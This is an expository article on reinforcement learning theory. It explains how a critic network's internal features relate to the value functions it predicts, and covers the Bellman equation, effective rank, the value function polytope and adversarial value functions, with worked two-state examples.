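# How Learning to Predict Value Shapes a Network's Internal Features

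## What a critic learns and how its features are measured

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which an agent, such as a game-playing program or a robot controller, learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. Many of these agents contain a critic, a neural network that predicts how much reward the agent will collect from its current situation onward. Training adjusts the critic only to make that prediction more accurate, but the network also develops internal features, which are the quantities it computes from its input before it produces the prediction. These features can contain much more information about the environment than the prediction needs, and in some training runs they contain less. Researchers disagree about what determines these features. Understanding the disagreement requires some mathematics, nearly all of it linear algebra.

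### States, rewards and the value function

At each time step, the environment is in some state and the agent chooses an action. The agent then receives a reward, which is a single number, and the environment moves to a next state with probabilities that depend only on the current state and the action. A policy is the agent's rule for choosing actions. The return is the sum of all future rewards, each multiplied by the discount γ once for every step until it arrives. The standard range for γ is from 0 up to but not including 1 (Echchahed and Castro, 2025, *A Survey of State Representation Learning for Deep Reinforcement Learning*). With γ = 0.9, a reward of 1 that arrives ten steps from now counts for about 0.35.

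The value function gives the expected return from each state under a fixed policy. If the environment has n states, the value function is a list of n numbers, so it is natural to write it as a vector V. Two other objects then describe everything relevant about the environment: a vector r, which holds the expected immediate reward in each state, and the transition matrix P, whose entry in row s and column s′ is the probability of moving from s to s′. The value of a state is its immediate reward plus the discounted average value of whatever state comes next. For all states at once, this is the Bellman equation:

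V = r + γPV

Collecting the V terms on one side and inverting gives

V = (I − γP)⁻¹r

where I is the identity matrix. The inverse always exists, because each row of P sums to 1 and γ is below 1.

Suppose an environment has two states, A and B. The agent always moves from A to B and then stays in B. Each step in B gives a reward of 1, and a step in A gives 0. With γ = 0.9, the value of B is 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10, and the value of A is 0.9 × 10 = 9.

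Many critics predict the value of taking a particular action in a particular state, usually written Q. The algebra is the same, but with one row per state–action pair instead of one per state.

### Features and the linear readout

Interesting environments have far too many states for a table of values, so a network has to compute the value from a description of the state. Its last layer is usually linear: it multiplies each activation in the layer before (the penultimate layer) by a weight and adds up the results. Those penultimate activations are the features. Stacking them for every state gives the feature matrix Φ, with n rows and d columns, and the critic's output is

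V ≈ Φw

where w is the vector of readout weights. Bellemare, Dabney and colleagues (2019), in *A Geometric Perspective on Optimal Representations for Reinforcement Learning*, call this a two-part approximation, since the map from features to value is linear while the map from states to features can be anything the network is able to compute. In older systems designers fixed the features in advance and the agent learned only w. A deep network learns both together.

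The number of features, d, is normally much smaller than the number of states, n. For any w, the output lies in the span of Φ, a d-dimensional subspace of the n-dimensional space of all functions of state. If the true value function V lies outside that subspace, the readout's best approximation in squared error is the projection of V onto it.

Many different feature matrices have the same span. Take a critic with two features, f₁ and f₂, and replace them with f₁ + f₂ and f₁ − f₂. Every value function that the old pair could express, the new pair can express too, with different weights. More generally, for any invertible d × d matrix A,

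Φw = (ΦA)(A⁻¹w)

so mixing the columns by A and undoing the mixture in the readout leaves every prediction as it was. The set of values that the features can express therefore fixes their span and nothing finer. A network's nonlinearities and its optimiser may still favour some mixtures over others, but one cannot tell which from the values alone.

Accurate prediction does not determine even the span of the features. As Bellemare and colleagues note, a single feature equal to the value function, read out with weight 1, predicts it perfectly. A critic with 512 features, one of which is the value function, does not need the other 511 to predict accurately. Lyle and Rowland (2021), in *On The Effect of Auxiliary Tasks on Representation Dynamics*, add that the span must contain the final value function for the critic to express it, but this may not be enough for the critic to learn it efficiently.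 A critic usually goes through a series of intermediate estimates, and good features should be able to express those as well.

### Monte Carlo regression and temporal-difference learning

The source of the intermediate estimates depends on the training method. Monte Carlo regression is ordinary supervised learning. The agent follows its policy, the training program adds up the discounted rewards that followed each visited state, and gradient descent adjusts the critic to bring its output closer to that total.

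Temporal-difference (TD) learning does not wait for the full return. After one step from s to s′ with reward r, it trains the estimate for s toward the target

r + γ × (the critic's own estimate for s′)

Bootstrapping means training an estimate toward a target that contains another of the network's estimates. Suppose all estimates in the two-state example start at 0. Monte Carlo regression uses the targets 9 and 10 for A and B from the beginning, while the first TD targets are 0 and 1. If each update moves the estimates all the way to their targets, the pair goes from (0, 1) to (0.9, 1.9) to (1.71, 2.71) and continues toward (9, 10), with the remaining gap shrinking by a tenth each time. Both methods reach the same values here, but the critic fits quite different target vectors along the way.

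TD learning is usually used in practice. Le Lan, Tu and colleagues (2023), in *Bootstrapped Representations in Reinforcement Learning*, point out that collecting full trajectories is impractical in large environments. Observed returns are also noisy, since they accumulate the randomness of every later step. However, TD learning can be less accurate when the features cannot express the true values. If the features are fixed and states are sampled as often as the policy visits them, Monte Carlo regression reaches the smallest mean squared error the features allow, whereas TD learning is only guaranteed to come within a factor of 1/(1 − γ) of it.

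Bootstrapping raises an awkward question about the gradient. The same weights produce the prediction for s and the target it should match, so gradient descent could shrink the error by changing either one. TD learning permits only a change in the prediction. Le Lan and colleagues write the squared error for one transition as

[φ(s)w − SG(r + γφ(s′)w)]²

where φ(s) is the row of features for state s and SG, the stop-gradient, is an instruction to treat whatever is inside the brackets as a constant when taking derivatives. In code, as the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains, the program computes the target with gradient tracking switched off. The result is a semi-gradient method. The target moves whenever the weights do, so in general no fixed loss function exists that TD learning is descending, and the standard theory of gradient descent does not apply. Letting the gradient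 flow through the target as well gives a different algorithm, the residual gradient method, with different solutions.

Learning can become unstable if every update shifts the targets, so most algorithms for deep networks compute the targets with a target network, a delayed copy of the critic. *Target Updates May Stabilize Linear Q-Learning* (2026) traces the two common versions to deep Q-networks (DQN), which copy the weights across at intervals, and deep deterministic policy gradient (DDPG), which moves the copy a small fraction of the way toward the current weights at each step. The delay can be as short as one gradient step, as in the critic that Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) analyse in *On the Feature Evolution of Temporal Difference Learning*. For linear models, *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) argues that target networks make learning steadier without changing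 the solution it reaches.

Many working critics fall between the two methods, bootstrapping to varying degrees. In proximal policy optimisation (PPO), for example, the critic's target combines rewards from several observed steps with older value estimates. *Mind the Phase* (Tommaselli, Godoy and colleagues, 2026) describes PPO as the most widely used algorithm for agents that learn from their own fresh experience.

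### Eigenvectors, singular vectors and the successor representation

An eigenvector of P is a function of state whose average over the next state is the same function multiplied by a number, the eigenvalue. The constant function is always an eigenvector, with eigenvalue 1, because averaging a constant leaves it unchanged. Other eigenvectors with eigenvalues near 1 change slowly as the agent moves. For instance, in a building of four rooms joined by narrow doorways, a function that is high in two neighbouring rooms and low in the other two is close to such an eigenvector, because an agent that wanders at random is nearly always in the same room one step later. When the eigenvalue is near 0, the function's expected next value barely depends on its current value.

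Some transition matrices lack a full set of real eigenvectors. Le Lan and colleagues give the example of three states visited in a fixed cycle, where the constant function is the only real eigenvector and P rotates every other function.

Singular vectors exist for any matrix, even one that is not square. The singular value decomposition expresses a matrix as a sum of terms, each the product of a column vector, a row vector and a non-negative number called a singular value. The column vectors are the left singular vectors, and they are perpendicular to one another. Keeping only the d terms with the largest singular values gives the closest approximation to the matrix, in total squared error, that any d column vectors can produce. The eigenvectors of a symmetric matrix can serve as its singular vectors, but for other matrices the two sets generally differ.

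The matrix (I − γP)⁻¹ in the solution of the Bellman equation is called the successor representation, which Dayan (1993) introduced in *Improving Generalization for Temporal Difference Learning*. Its entry in row s and column s′ is the expected discounted number of visits to s′ by an agent that starts in s. In the two-state example, the row for A is (1, 9), since an agent starting in A is there once and spends the rest of its discounted time in B, and the row for B is (0, 10). Multiplying the matrix by the rewards (0, 1) recovers the values 9 and 10. Dayan argued that a learner should generalise between two states to the extent that their successors are alike, and states with similar successors have similar rows in this matrix. Each column is the value function for a reward of 1 in that column's state and 0 everywhere else.

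The successor representation has the same eigenvectors as P, but each eigenvalue λ of P becomes 1/(1 − γλ). With γ = 0.9, an eigenvalue of 1 becomes 10 and an eigenvalue of 0 becomes 1, so the slowly changing functions dominate. The singular vectors of the successor representation can differ from its eigenvectors. In the two-state example, the leading eigenvector is (1, 1), which weights A and B equally, while the leading left singular vector is roughly (0.67, 0.74), which gives B more weight.

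### Effective rank and subspace distance

The ordinary rank of a feature matrix counts its independent columns. This is nearly useless for a trained network, because tiny numerical differences make almost every column independent of the rest. Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues (2020), in *Implicit Under-Parameterization Inhibits Data-Efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning*, instead use the effective rank, the smallest number of singular values that together make up at least 99% of the sum of them all. For example, the singular values 100, 10, 1, 0.5 and 0.5 sum to 112. The two largest make up 98.2% of that sum and the three largest make up 99.1%, so the effective rank is 3, although the ordinary rank is 5. A low effective rank means that the network's features for different states differ mainly along a few directions.

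Large environments have too many states to list, so researchers estimate the figure from a sample. *Freeze, Don't Clone* (2026), for example, passes 1,024 state–action pairs through the critic, records the penultimate-layer activations, subtracts each feature's mean and then applies the 99% threshold.

Reported ranks are not always comparable. *Simplicial Embeddings Improve Sample Efficiency in Actor-Critic Agents* (2025) applies the 99% threshold to variance, which in effect squares the singular values first. This gives 2 for the five numbers above, ignoring the subtraction of means. Tommaselli and colleagues use a smoother definition based on entropy, which gives about 1.5. *Gauging, Measuring, and Controlling Critic Complexity in Actor-Critic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) computes an entropy from the critic's weight matrices instead of its features. Pooling all states into one number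 can also hide differences between them. In walking robots, Tommaselli and colleagues measured how many independent directions of input the policy network responds to. Two network designs had similar overall scores, 9.77 and 9.85, but one responded to 1.36 more directions when most feet were off the ground than when most were on it, while the other responded to only 0.11 more.

Effective rank also depends on the scale of the features, not just their span. If one feature grows a thousandfold and its readout weight shrinks to match, the critic can still express the same values, but that feature now dominates the sum of singular values and the effective rank falls. A drop in effective rank therefore shows that the singular values have become more uneven, but does not by itself prove that there are values the critic can no longer express. Still, directions with very small singular values are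 slow to learn from and easily obscured by noise.

To compare spans directly, Le Lan and colleagues use a normalised distance between subspaces. Let P₁ and P₂ be the projections onto two d-dimensional subspaces (these are not transition matrices, despite the letter). Each is an n × n matrix that sends any function of state to the nearest point in its subspace. The distance is

1 − Tr(P₁P₂)/d

where Tr, the trace, is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. It is 0 when the subspaces coincide and 1 when they are perpendicular. A floor and a wall, two planes that share one line and are otherwise at right angles, are at distance 1/2. As *Averaging orthogonal projectors* (2012) points out, many matrices describe the same subspace but only one projection does, so this measure ignores the arbitrary mixing of features that the readout can undo. The leading eigenvector and the leading left singular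 vector of the two-state example are at a distance of just 0.0025.

A distance means little without a baseline, such as the average distance between a randomly chosen subspace and any fixed one. This is 1 − d/n, or 0.94 for three features and 50 states. A bigger limitation is that measuring the distance requires a reference for the features, such as the leading eigenvectors of P, and P is unknown outside small or artificial environments. Effective rank requires only the activations, so it is much easier to measure in a large network.

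### What could decide the features

If accurate prediction takes only one direction out of several hundred, something else must determine the rest. The targets might do so, with the features following whichever value functions the critic has to predict. The learning method might also be responsible. Le Lan and colleagues found that TD and Monte Carlo training generally produce different features, and Kumar and colleagues attribute a fall in effective rank to bootstrapping. A third possibility is that the network and its optimiser are responsible, since they could push features toward low rank on almost any task. Lyle and Rowland conclude that how an agent learns matters as well as what it learns. But Li and colleagues, writing in November 2026, still count how features emerge under real TD updates among the less understood parts of the subject.

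## The shape of the set of all value functions

Each policy has one value function, and an agent changes its policy as it learns, so its critic has to predict a series of value functions. If the features depend on those targets, it helps to know which value functions are possible. *The Value Function Polytope in Reinforcement Learning* (Dadashi, Ali Taïga and colleagues, 2019) describes the set of possible value functions for environments with finitely many states and actions. With n states, every value function is a point in n-dimensional space. The points for all policies together form a polytope, a bounded shape with flat sides, such as a polygon in two dimensions. The polytope need not be convex, since it can have dents and two parts of it can touch at a single point.

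The flat sides are surprising. The policy affects both r and P in V = (I − γP)⁻¹r, and matrix inversion is nonlinear, so one would expect curved sides.

### A two-state example

Suppose an agent is in state 1 or state 2, and at each step it either stays or switches to the other state. Staying pays 1 in state 1 and 3 in state 2, switching pays nothing, and γ is 0.5. A deterministic policy always takes the same action in a given state, so there are four of them:

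| In state 1 | In state 2 | Value of state 1 | Value of state 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| stay | stay | 2 | 6 |
| switch | stay | 3 | 6 |
| stay | switch | 2 | 1 |
| switch | switch | 0 | 0 |

An agent that always stays in state 1 collects 1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + … = 2, and one that always stays in state 2 collects three times as much, or 6. Under the best policy, in the second row, an agent in state 1 earns nothing for switching to state 2 and then collects half of 6, for a total of 3.

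A policy can also choose at random. Let p be the probability of staying in state 1 and q the probability of staying in state 2. The Bellman equation becomes

V₁ = p(1 + 0.5V₁) + (1 − p)(0.5V₂)

V₂ = q(3 + 0.5V₂) + (1 − q)(0.5V₁)

Each bracket is the backup of one action, which is its immediate reward plus the discounted value of the state it leads to. V₁ is a weighted average of the two backups in state 1, so it lies between them, and the same holds for V₂ in state 2. Conversely, if a pair of numbers meets both conditions, some p and q satisfy the equations. The Bellman equation has only one solution for each policy, so the pair is that policy's value function. *The Value Function Semi-Algebraic Set in POMDPs* (Anderson and Montúfar, 2026) gives this test for any number of states and actions. A vector is a value function exactly when each state's entry lies between the lowest and highest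 backups in that state.

In state 1, V₁ lies between its two backups if V₁ ≥ 2 and V₂ ≥ 2V₁, or if V₁ ≤ 2 and V₂ ≤ 2V₁. The condition for state 2 requires V₂ to be at least V₁/2 and at most 6. Together these conditions describe two triangles that meet at (2, 4). One has corners (2, 4), (2, 6) and (3, 6), and the other has corners (0, 0), (2, 1) and (2, 4).

The agent gets the value (2, 4) by staying in state 2 with probability 0.75, whatever it does in state 1. No deterministic policy has this value. In state 1, staying gives 1 + 0.5 × 2 = 2 and switching gives 0.5 × 4 = 2, so p makes no difference. In state 2, staying gives 5 and switching gives 1, so the expected value is 0.75 × 5 + 0.25 × 1 = 4.

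The set is not convex. The point (1, 3) is halfway between the value functions (0, 0) and (2, 6), but no policy has the value (1, 3). If state 1 were worth 1 and state 2 were worth 3, both actions in state 1 would have a backup of 1.5, so state 1 would have to be worth 1.5, not 1.

### The line theorem

The main step in the proof by Dadashi and colleagues is the line theorem. If the policy changes in only one state, the value function moves along a straight line segment, and no state gains value while another loses it. The two ends of the segment are the value functions of policies that are deterministic in that state. This holds for any number of actions there.

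To see why, suppose the policy changes only in state s, and write M for the successor representation (I − γP)⁻¹ of the old policy. With r′, P′ and V′ for the new policy, subtracting one Bellman equation from the other and rearranging gives

V′ − V = M[(r′ − r) + γ(P′ − P)V′]

The agent behaves as before everywhere except in s, so the two reward vectors differ only in entry s and the two transition matrices only in row s. This leaves a single nonzero entry in the square brackets, so V′ − V is a multiple of one column of M. The column's entries are expected discounted visits to s, so none is negative. A change of behaviour in s changes the value of every other state in proportion to how much the agent visits s when starting from that state.

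The Sherman–Morrison formula also gives the distance moved. It computes the inverse of a matrix from the old inverse when the change to the matrix is simple enough, and a change to a single row always is. Let m be column s of M, let Δr be the change in expected reward in s, and let w be γ times the change in row s of the transition matrix. If the policy goes a fraction μ of the way from the old action probabilities to the new ones, the value function becomes

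V + m × μ(Δr + w·V) / (1 − μ w·m)

where the dot means multiplying two vectors entry by entry and adding up the results. Only μ varies here, so the value function stays on the line through V in the direction m, and it never turns back. But μ also appears in the denominator, which means that equal steps in the policy produce unequal steps in value.

Take the policy that stays in state 1 and switches in state 2, with values (2, 1), and raise the probability q of staying in state 2. An agent in state 1 never visits state 2 under this policy, so m is (0, 1) and only V₂ changes. Here Δr = 3, w·V = −0.5 and w·m = 0.5, which gives

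V₂ = 1 + 2.5q / (1 − 0.5q)

As q increases from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.25, V₂ rises from 1 to 1.71, 2.67, 4 and 6. The last step adds almost three times as much value as the first. An agent that stays in state 2 chooses there again, so a higher probability of staying benefits it each time.

The steps shrink instead if the new action takes the agent away from s. In an example from Dadashi and colleagues, an agent can either wait and receive no reward or leave and receive a reward of 1, which ends the episode. If it leaves with probability μ at each step, the value of its state is μ/(1 − γ(1 − μ)). With γ = 0.99, each step of delay lowers the reward's value by only 1%, so a leaving probability of 1% already gives a value of 0.50, and raising it to 100% only doubles that.

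The theorem does not extend to changes in two states at once. Let the agent stay with the same probability t in both states, and raise t from 0 to 1. The values are then

V₁ = 4t − t/(1.5 − t)

V₂ = 4t + t/(1.5 − t)

This path from (0, 0) to (2, 6) is curved, and V₁ rises to about 2.10 at t = 0.89 before falling back to 2. Still, changing the policy in one state at a time connects any two value functions by a path of at most n straight segments.

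### Dimensions, boundary and convex hull

The same argument works when the policy can change in several states. If the policy is fixed in k states, the value function can move only along the columns of M for the other n − k states, so it stays in a flat slice of n − k dimensions. For instance, fixing the policy in seven of ten states leaves a three-dimensional slice. Dadashi and colleagues also prove the converse, that every value function in the slice belongs to some policy that keeps the fixed choices.

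This makes it possible to find the boundary of the set. Consider a value function that no policy can produce while being deterministic in some state. A policy with this value function can then shift its action probabilities either way in every state, and each shift moves the value function along a different column of M. These columns are independent because M is invertible. Small shifts can therefore move the value function in any direction, so it lies in the interior. It follows that every point on the boundary is the value function of a policy that is deterministic in at least one state. (Some policies of this kind have values in the interior as well.)

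In the example, policies that always stay in state 1 give the vertical segment from (2, 1) to (2, 6), and policies that always switch out of state 1 give the segment from (0, 0) to (3, 6). The set narrows to a point at (2, 4) because the two segments cross there. Policies that always stay in state 2 give the top edge, from (2, 6) to (3, 6), and policies that always switch out of state 2 give the bottom edge, from (0, 0) to (2, 1).

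We can now show by induction that the sides are flat. Fixing one action in one state confines the value function to a hyperplane, a flat slice with one dimension fewer than the whole space. Because there are finitely many states and actions to choose from, finitely many of these hyperplanes cover the boundary. Within each hyperplane, the value functions form the same kind of set for a problem with one fewer free state. When no free states are left, the set is a single point.

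The line theorem also implies that the whole set lies inside the convex hull of the deterministic policies' value functions, which is the smallest convex shape that contains them. Any policy's value function lies on a segment between the value functions of two policies that are deterministic in state 1. Each of those lies on a segment between the value functions of two policies that are deterministic in states 1 and 2, and so on through all the states. Every value function is therefore a weighted average of the value functions of deterministic policies.

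The hull can be much larger than the set itself. In the stay-or-switch example, the hull has an area of 7.5, while the two triangles cover 4. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) gives a similar calculation for a two-state engine-replacement problem, where the polytope has an area of 28.00 and its hull 39.36.

The polytope's corner at (2, 4) belongs to no deterministic policy, and Dadashi and colleagues also found deterministic policies whose values are not at corners. But the corners of the hull always belong to deterministic policies. The value functions at these corners are the adversarial value functions that Bellemare and colleagues use to define good features. Listing them all is impractical except in tiny environments, since 20 states with two actions each already allow more than a million deterministic policies.

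### Describing the set by hyperplanes

The proof that the set is a polytope does not provide a convenient way to write it down. *Geometric Policy Iteration for Markov Decision Processes* (Wu and De Loera, 2022) took a step toward this by drawing one hyperplane for every pair of a state and an action. Each hyperplane contains all vectors in which that state's value equals that action's backup. In the stay-or-switch example, the hyperplanes are four lines: V₁ = 2, V₂ = 2V₁, V₂ = 6 and V₂ = V₁/2. They divide the plane into 11 cells, and the polytope fills exactly two of them.

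Wu and De Loera proved that the boundary of the polytope always consists of pieces of these hyperplanes. The same hyperplanes bound a second, convex region, which contains the vectors in which every state's value is at least as high as each of its backups. Standard linear programming methods use this region to find the best policy. In the example, it touches the two triangles only at (3, 6), the optimal value function.

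Their experiments led them to the stronger conjecture that if the polytope contains any part of a cell's interior, it contains the whole cell. *The Geometry of Robust Value Functions* (Wang, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) gives a formula, equivalent to the backup test above, that implies this conjecture. By that formula, whether a vector is a value function depends only on which side of each hyperplane it lies on. All vectors inside a cell lie on the same sides, so either all of them are value functions or none are.

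Wu and De Loera also used the line theorem to design an algorithm called geometric policy iteration. In each state, ordinary policy iteration, a standard method for finding the best policy, picks the action with the highest backup under the current value function. That action is not always the one at the top end of the line segment. Geometric policy iteration uses the Sherman–Morrison formula to compute the true value of each possible change, moves to the top end, and updates all values before moving to the next state. On random environments with 100 to 1,000 states, it needed fewer sweeps through the states than ordinary policy iteration in almost every test.

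The flat sides depend on assumptions about the environment. Wang and colleagues study robust values, where the transition probabilities are uncertain and a policy's value is what it earns under the worst possible ones. If the agent's behaviour in one state is fixed, each possible set of transition probabilities from that state gives a hyperplane. These hyperplanes all pass through a point where every state has the same value, since it doesn't matter there which state comes next. Taking the worst case at every point turns the hyperplanes into a cone. The set of robust value functions can therefore have curved sides, although it is still a polytope under some common kinds of uncertainty. Wang and colleagues found it very difficult to derive a line theorem for this setting.

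Curves also appear when the agent cannot tell some states apart. If states 1 and 2 look identical and the agent has no memory, it has to stay with the same probability t in both. The possible value functions then form only the curved path from (0, 0) to (2, 6) described earlier. Staying with probability 0.89 is best from state 1, but always staying is best from state 2, so the best policy depends on where the agent starts. In a fully observed environment, one policy is best from every state.

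Anderson and Montúfar prove that polynomial equations and inequalities always describe the set for memoryless agents of this kind. They also trained policies by gradient ascent on random environments, using 50 starting points per environment. When the agent could observe the full state, the runs reached nearly the same values, but under partial observation they often got stuck at different local optima. Giving the agent some memory reduced these differences but did not remove them. Many practical agents see only part of the state, for instance through a camera, so the polytope is at best an approximation for them.

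### Estimates outside the polytope

Even in a fully observed environment, the polytope contains only the value functions of actual policies, and a learner's estimates can fall outside it before they converge. Value iteration, for example, repeatedly replaces each state's estimate with its highest backup. Starting from (0, 0) in the stay-or-switch example, it produces (1, 3), (1.5, 4.5), (2.25, 5.25) and (2.625, 5.625) and continues toward (3, 6). No policy has (1, 3) or (1.5, 4.5) as its value function. In the engine example from the survey, the first 13 estimates fall outside the polytope. *MDP Geometry, Normalization and Reward Balancing Solvers* (2024) introduces the term pseudo-policies for the objects that correspond to such vectors, and *Geometric Re-Analysis of Classical MDP Solving Algorithms* (2025) uses the same idea to study how standard algorithms converge.

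Value estimates can fall outside the polytope even when the policy never changes. If a critic learns the value of the best policy by TD learning, its first full update from (0, 0) leads to (0, 3), which is outside the polytope. With Monte Carlo regression, the average target stays at (3, 6). The polytope therefore describes the targets of Monte Carlo regression better than those of TD learning.

Some recent work studies the path of the estimates instead of the set of value functions. In the value iteration example, the error is 1.5 in both states after the second update, then 0.75, then 0.375. An error that is the same everywhere does not affect which action looks best, so the agent already chooses correctly while its values are still far off. *Beyond the Bellman Fixed Point* (Lee, 2026) proves a general version for value iteration on state–action pairs. After finitely many updates, the estimates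 get close enough to the line of vectors that differ from the optimal values by a constant, and from then on the agent's choices are optimal. If the environment mixes well under all policies, the estimates approach this line faster than they approach the optimal values themselves. *On Reward-Balancing Methods for Reinforcement Learning* (Baroncini, Gharesifard and Notarstefano, 2026) analyses methods that find the best policy differently. They adjust the rewards, without changing which policies are optimal, until taking the action with the highest immediate reward is optimal.

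### From the polytope to features

The polytope limits what a small number of features can express. Its dimension is the number of states in which the agent's choice makes a difference. If only three of 50 states offer a meaningful choice, all value functions lie in a three-dimensional slice, and four features are enough to express every one of them exactly, with three for the directions within the slice and one for its position. But if the choice matters in every state, the polytope has as many dimensions as there are states, so a critic with fewer features than states must predict some value functions inaccurately.

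The geometry applies to a single reward function, and it does not determine which policies the agent will go through during training or how often it will visit each state. It also does not involve a network, so the two triangles are the same whether the critic is a table with two entries or a network with a million weights. Dadashi and colleagues left open how this geometry relates to function approximation.

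## First view: features follow the value functions being predicted

Bellemare and colleagues connected the value polytope to a network's features. Their analysis supports the view that training should give a flexible enough network whatever features best fit the value functions it has to predict. If so, anyone with a full list of those value functions could work out the span of the features without knowing anything about the optimiser.

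### A single target

A critic with only one value function to predict needs only one feature, equal to that function, and its other features can be anything. This solution can work poorly when the policy changes. Suppose a critic for the stay-or-switch environment has a single feature, equal to the value function (2, 1) of the policy that stays in state 1 and switches in state 2. If the agent then stays in both states, the values become (2, 6), but with this feature the critic can only output multiples of (2, 1). The closest one is (4, 2), which has a squared error of 2² + 4² = 20.

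A critic that had learned the optimal values (3, 6) would happen to do better, with a squared error of at most 1.8 for any policy, but nothing in the training ensures this. In *The Value-Improvement Path*, Dabney, Barreto and colleagues (2020) show that features that fit one policy's value functions perfectly will fit another policy's at least as well as the first policy's value functions do, and that no stronger guarantee is possible.

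### Fitting every policy

Bellemare and colleagues therefore look for features that work for all policies. Let ΠV be the readout's best approximation of V, its projection onto the span of Φ. The representation error of Φ is its squared error on the policy that it fits worst:

L(Φ) = max over all policies π of ‖ΠV^π − V^π‖²

The representation learning problem is to choose d features, where d is smaller than the number of states n, that minimize L(Φ). Geometrically, this means choosing the d-dimensional subspace that minimizes the distance to the farthest point of the polytope.

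There are infinitely many policies, but checking the corners of the polytope's convex hull is enough to find the largest squared distance from any value function to a flat subspace. This squared distance is a convex function, so its value at a weighted average of points can't exceed its largest value at those points. Every value function is a weighted average of hull corners, and each corner is the value function of a deterministic policy, so there are only finitely many to check.

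In the stay-or-switch example, the corners are (0, 0), (2, 1), (3, 6) and (2, 6). With one feature, the span is a line through the origin. Tilting the line toward (2, 1) moves it away from (2, 6), and vice versa, so the best line is equally far from both. It runs through (4, 7), which is (0.50, 0.87) when scaled to length 1. Its worst squared error is 100/65, or about 1.54.

A low representation error also limits how badly an agent can act. Least-squares policy iteration alternates between fitting values and improving the policy. If it uses the optimal features, the squared gap between its policies' values and the optimal values eventually falls to at most a constant times L(Φ). However, such constants can be very large. In a similar bound from Dabney and colleagues, an intermediate approximation error of ε allows a final error of 2γε/(1 − γ)², which is 19,800ε when γ = 0.99.

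### How a weighting picks out a corner

To find a corner, Bellemare and colleagues give every state x a weight δ(x), which can be positive or negative. They then look for the policy that maximises δ·V, the weighted sum of the state values. This sum is linear in V, so its maximum is always at a corner of the hull, and for almost every δ it is at only one corner. The value function there is the adversarial value function for δ. In the example, four choices of δ are enough to find all the corners:

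| Weights δ | In state 1 | In state 2 | Adversarial value function |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | switch | stay | (3, 6) |
| (1, −1) | stay | switch | (2, 1) |
| (−1, 1) | stay | stay | (2, 6) |
| (−1, −1) | switch | switch | (0, 0) |

Adversarial value functions get their name from the worst-case problem. For any set of features, the value function with the largest error is the adversarial value function for some weights δ perpendicular to the features' span. For example, the weights (7, −4) are perpendicular to the best line, which passes through (4, 7). The adversarial value function is (2, 1) for these weights and (2, 6) for the opposite weights.

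When all the weights are positive, the best policy is the ordinary optimal one. Mixed signs are harder, because an action in one state affects the values of others. For δ = (1, −0.1), the maximum is at (3, 6), where the weighted sum is 2.4, compared with 1.9 at (2, 1). The best policy makes state 2's value as high as possible despite its negative weight, because an agent that starts in state 1 moves to state 2 and collects all its reward there.

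What matters is the total weight that flows through a state, which Bellemare and colleagues define by a reverse Bellman equation:

d = δ + γPᵀd

The ordinary Bellman equation carries value back from each next state to the current one. The reverse equation carries weight forward, from each state to the states that the agent visits next, with a discount at every step. For δ = (1, −0.1) and the policy that switches in state 1 and stays in state 2, d₁ is 1. The other equation is d₂ = −0.1 + 0.5(d₁ + d₂), so d₂ is 0.8. Bellemare and colleagues prove that the best policy for δ takes the action with the highest backup wherever d is positive, and the action with the lowest backup wherever d is negative. (They assume that rewards depend only on the state, but the result also holds when they depend on the action, as they do here.)

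By the line theorem, changing the policy in state x moves the value function along column x of the successor representation, and d(x) is the weighted sum of that column. A policy change in x that raises values therefore raises δ·V if d(x) is positive and lowers it if d(x) is negative.

This result also limits the number of adversarial value functions. If we fix whether the policy maximises or minimises at each state, the value of each state must equal either its highest or its lowest backup. Each application of these equations shrinks the largest difference between any two candidate vectors by a factor of at least 1/γ, so there is exactly one solution. Every adversarial value function is the solution for some pattern of these choices, and n states have only 2ⁿ patterns. With 104 states and four actions, this cuts the number of candidates from about 4 × 10⁶² deterministic policies to at most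 2 × 10³¹ value functions. With two actions per state, it is no improvement, because there are only 2ⁿ deterministic policies.

### From the worst case to the average

Even 2ⁿ value functions are far too many to list, and a maximum is awkward to minimise by gradient descent. Bellemare and colleagues therefore replace the maximum with an average over a chosen set of value functions. The result is the usual loss for a network that predicts several things from the same features. Extra predictions added to shape the features are called auxiliary tasks.

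The average has a simple solution. By Pythagoras' theorem,

‖V‖² = ‖ΠV‖² + ‖V − ΠV‖²

The left side does not depend on the features, so minimizing the average error is the same as maximizing the average of ‖ΠV‖². If u₁, …, u_d are perpendicular vectors of length 1 that span the same space as the features, then ‖ΠV‖² is the sum of the terms (uᵢ·V)². The average of (u·V)² is uᵀCu, where C is the average of the matrices VVᵀ. The average of ‖ΠV‖² is therefore largest when the uᵢ are the d eigenvectors of C with the largest eigenvalues.

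These vectors are the principal components of the targets, computed without subtracting the mean. They are also the top d left singular vectors of the matrix whose columns are the targets. If the d-th eigenvalue is larger than the next one, every solution has the same span.

This theorem is the best argument for the view that targets determine features. It assumes nothing about the optimiser, and its only assumption about the architecture is that the network can give each state any features. Two very different networks that both reach the minimum must therefore have features with the same span. However, the theorem requires the targets to have at least d independent directions. If they have fewer, as with a single value function, some of the features are left undetermined.

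For the four corners of the stay-or-switch example, the eigenvalues of the summed matrix are about 87.5 and 2.5. A single feature along the leading eigenvector, about (0.41, 0.91), captures 97% of the total squared length of the targets. Its worst squared error is 1.98, at (2, 1), compared with 1.54 for the worst-case optimum. The vector (2, 1) is much shorter than (2, 6) and (3, 6), so it has little influence on the average.

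The result also depends on how often each target appears. If (2, 1) appeared about 4.4 times as often as each of the other corners, the principal component would be the worst-case optimum. The theorem therefore determines which features a given set of targets produces, but someone still has to choose the targets.

### Proto-value functions

One choice of targets gives proto-value functions, which are older than this theory. Sridhar Mahadevan proposed them in 2005 and developed them with Mauro Maggioni. They vary smoothly across the environment, and the original method computed them from a graph connecting neighbouring states. More recent versions use the top left-singular vectors of the successor representation for an agent that chooses its actions uniformly at random.

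Bellemare and colleagues show that these features also come from predicting value functions. The targets are the n columns of the random policy's successor representation M, each of which is the value function for a reward of 1 in a single state. The best d features for predicting all of them therefore span the same subspace as the top d left singular vectors of M. Random rewards give the same result if their entries are independent with mean 0 and equal variance, because C is then proportional to MMᵀ, whose eigenvectors are the left singular vectors of M. *Towards a Better Understanding of Representation Dynamics under TD-learning* (2023) recommends random rewards as an auxiliary task for TD learning.

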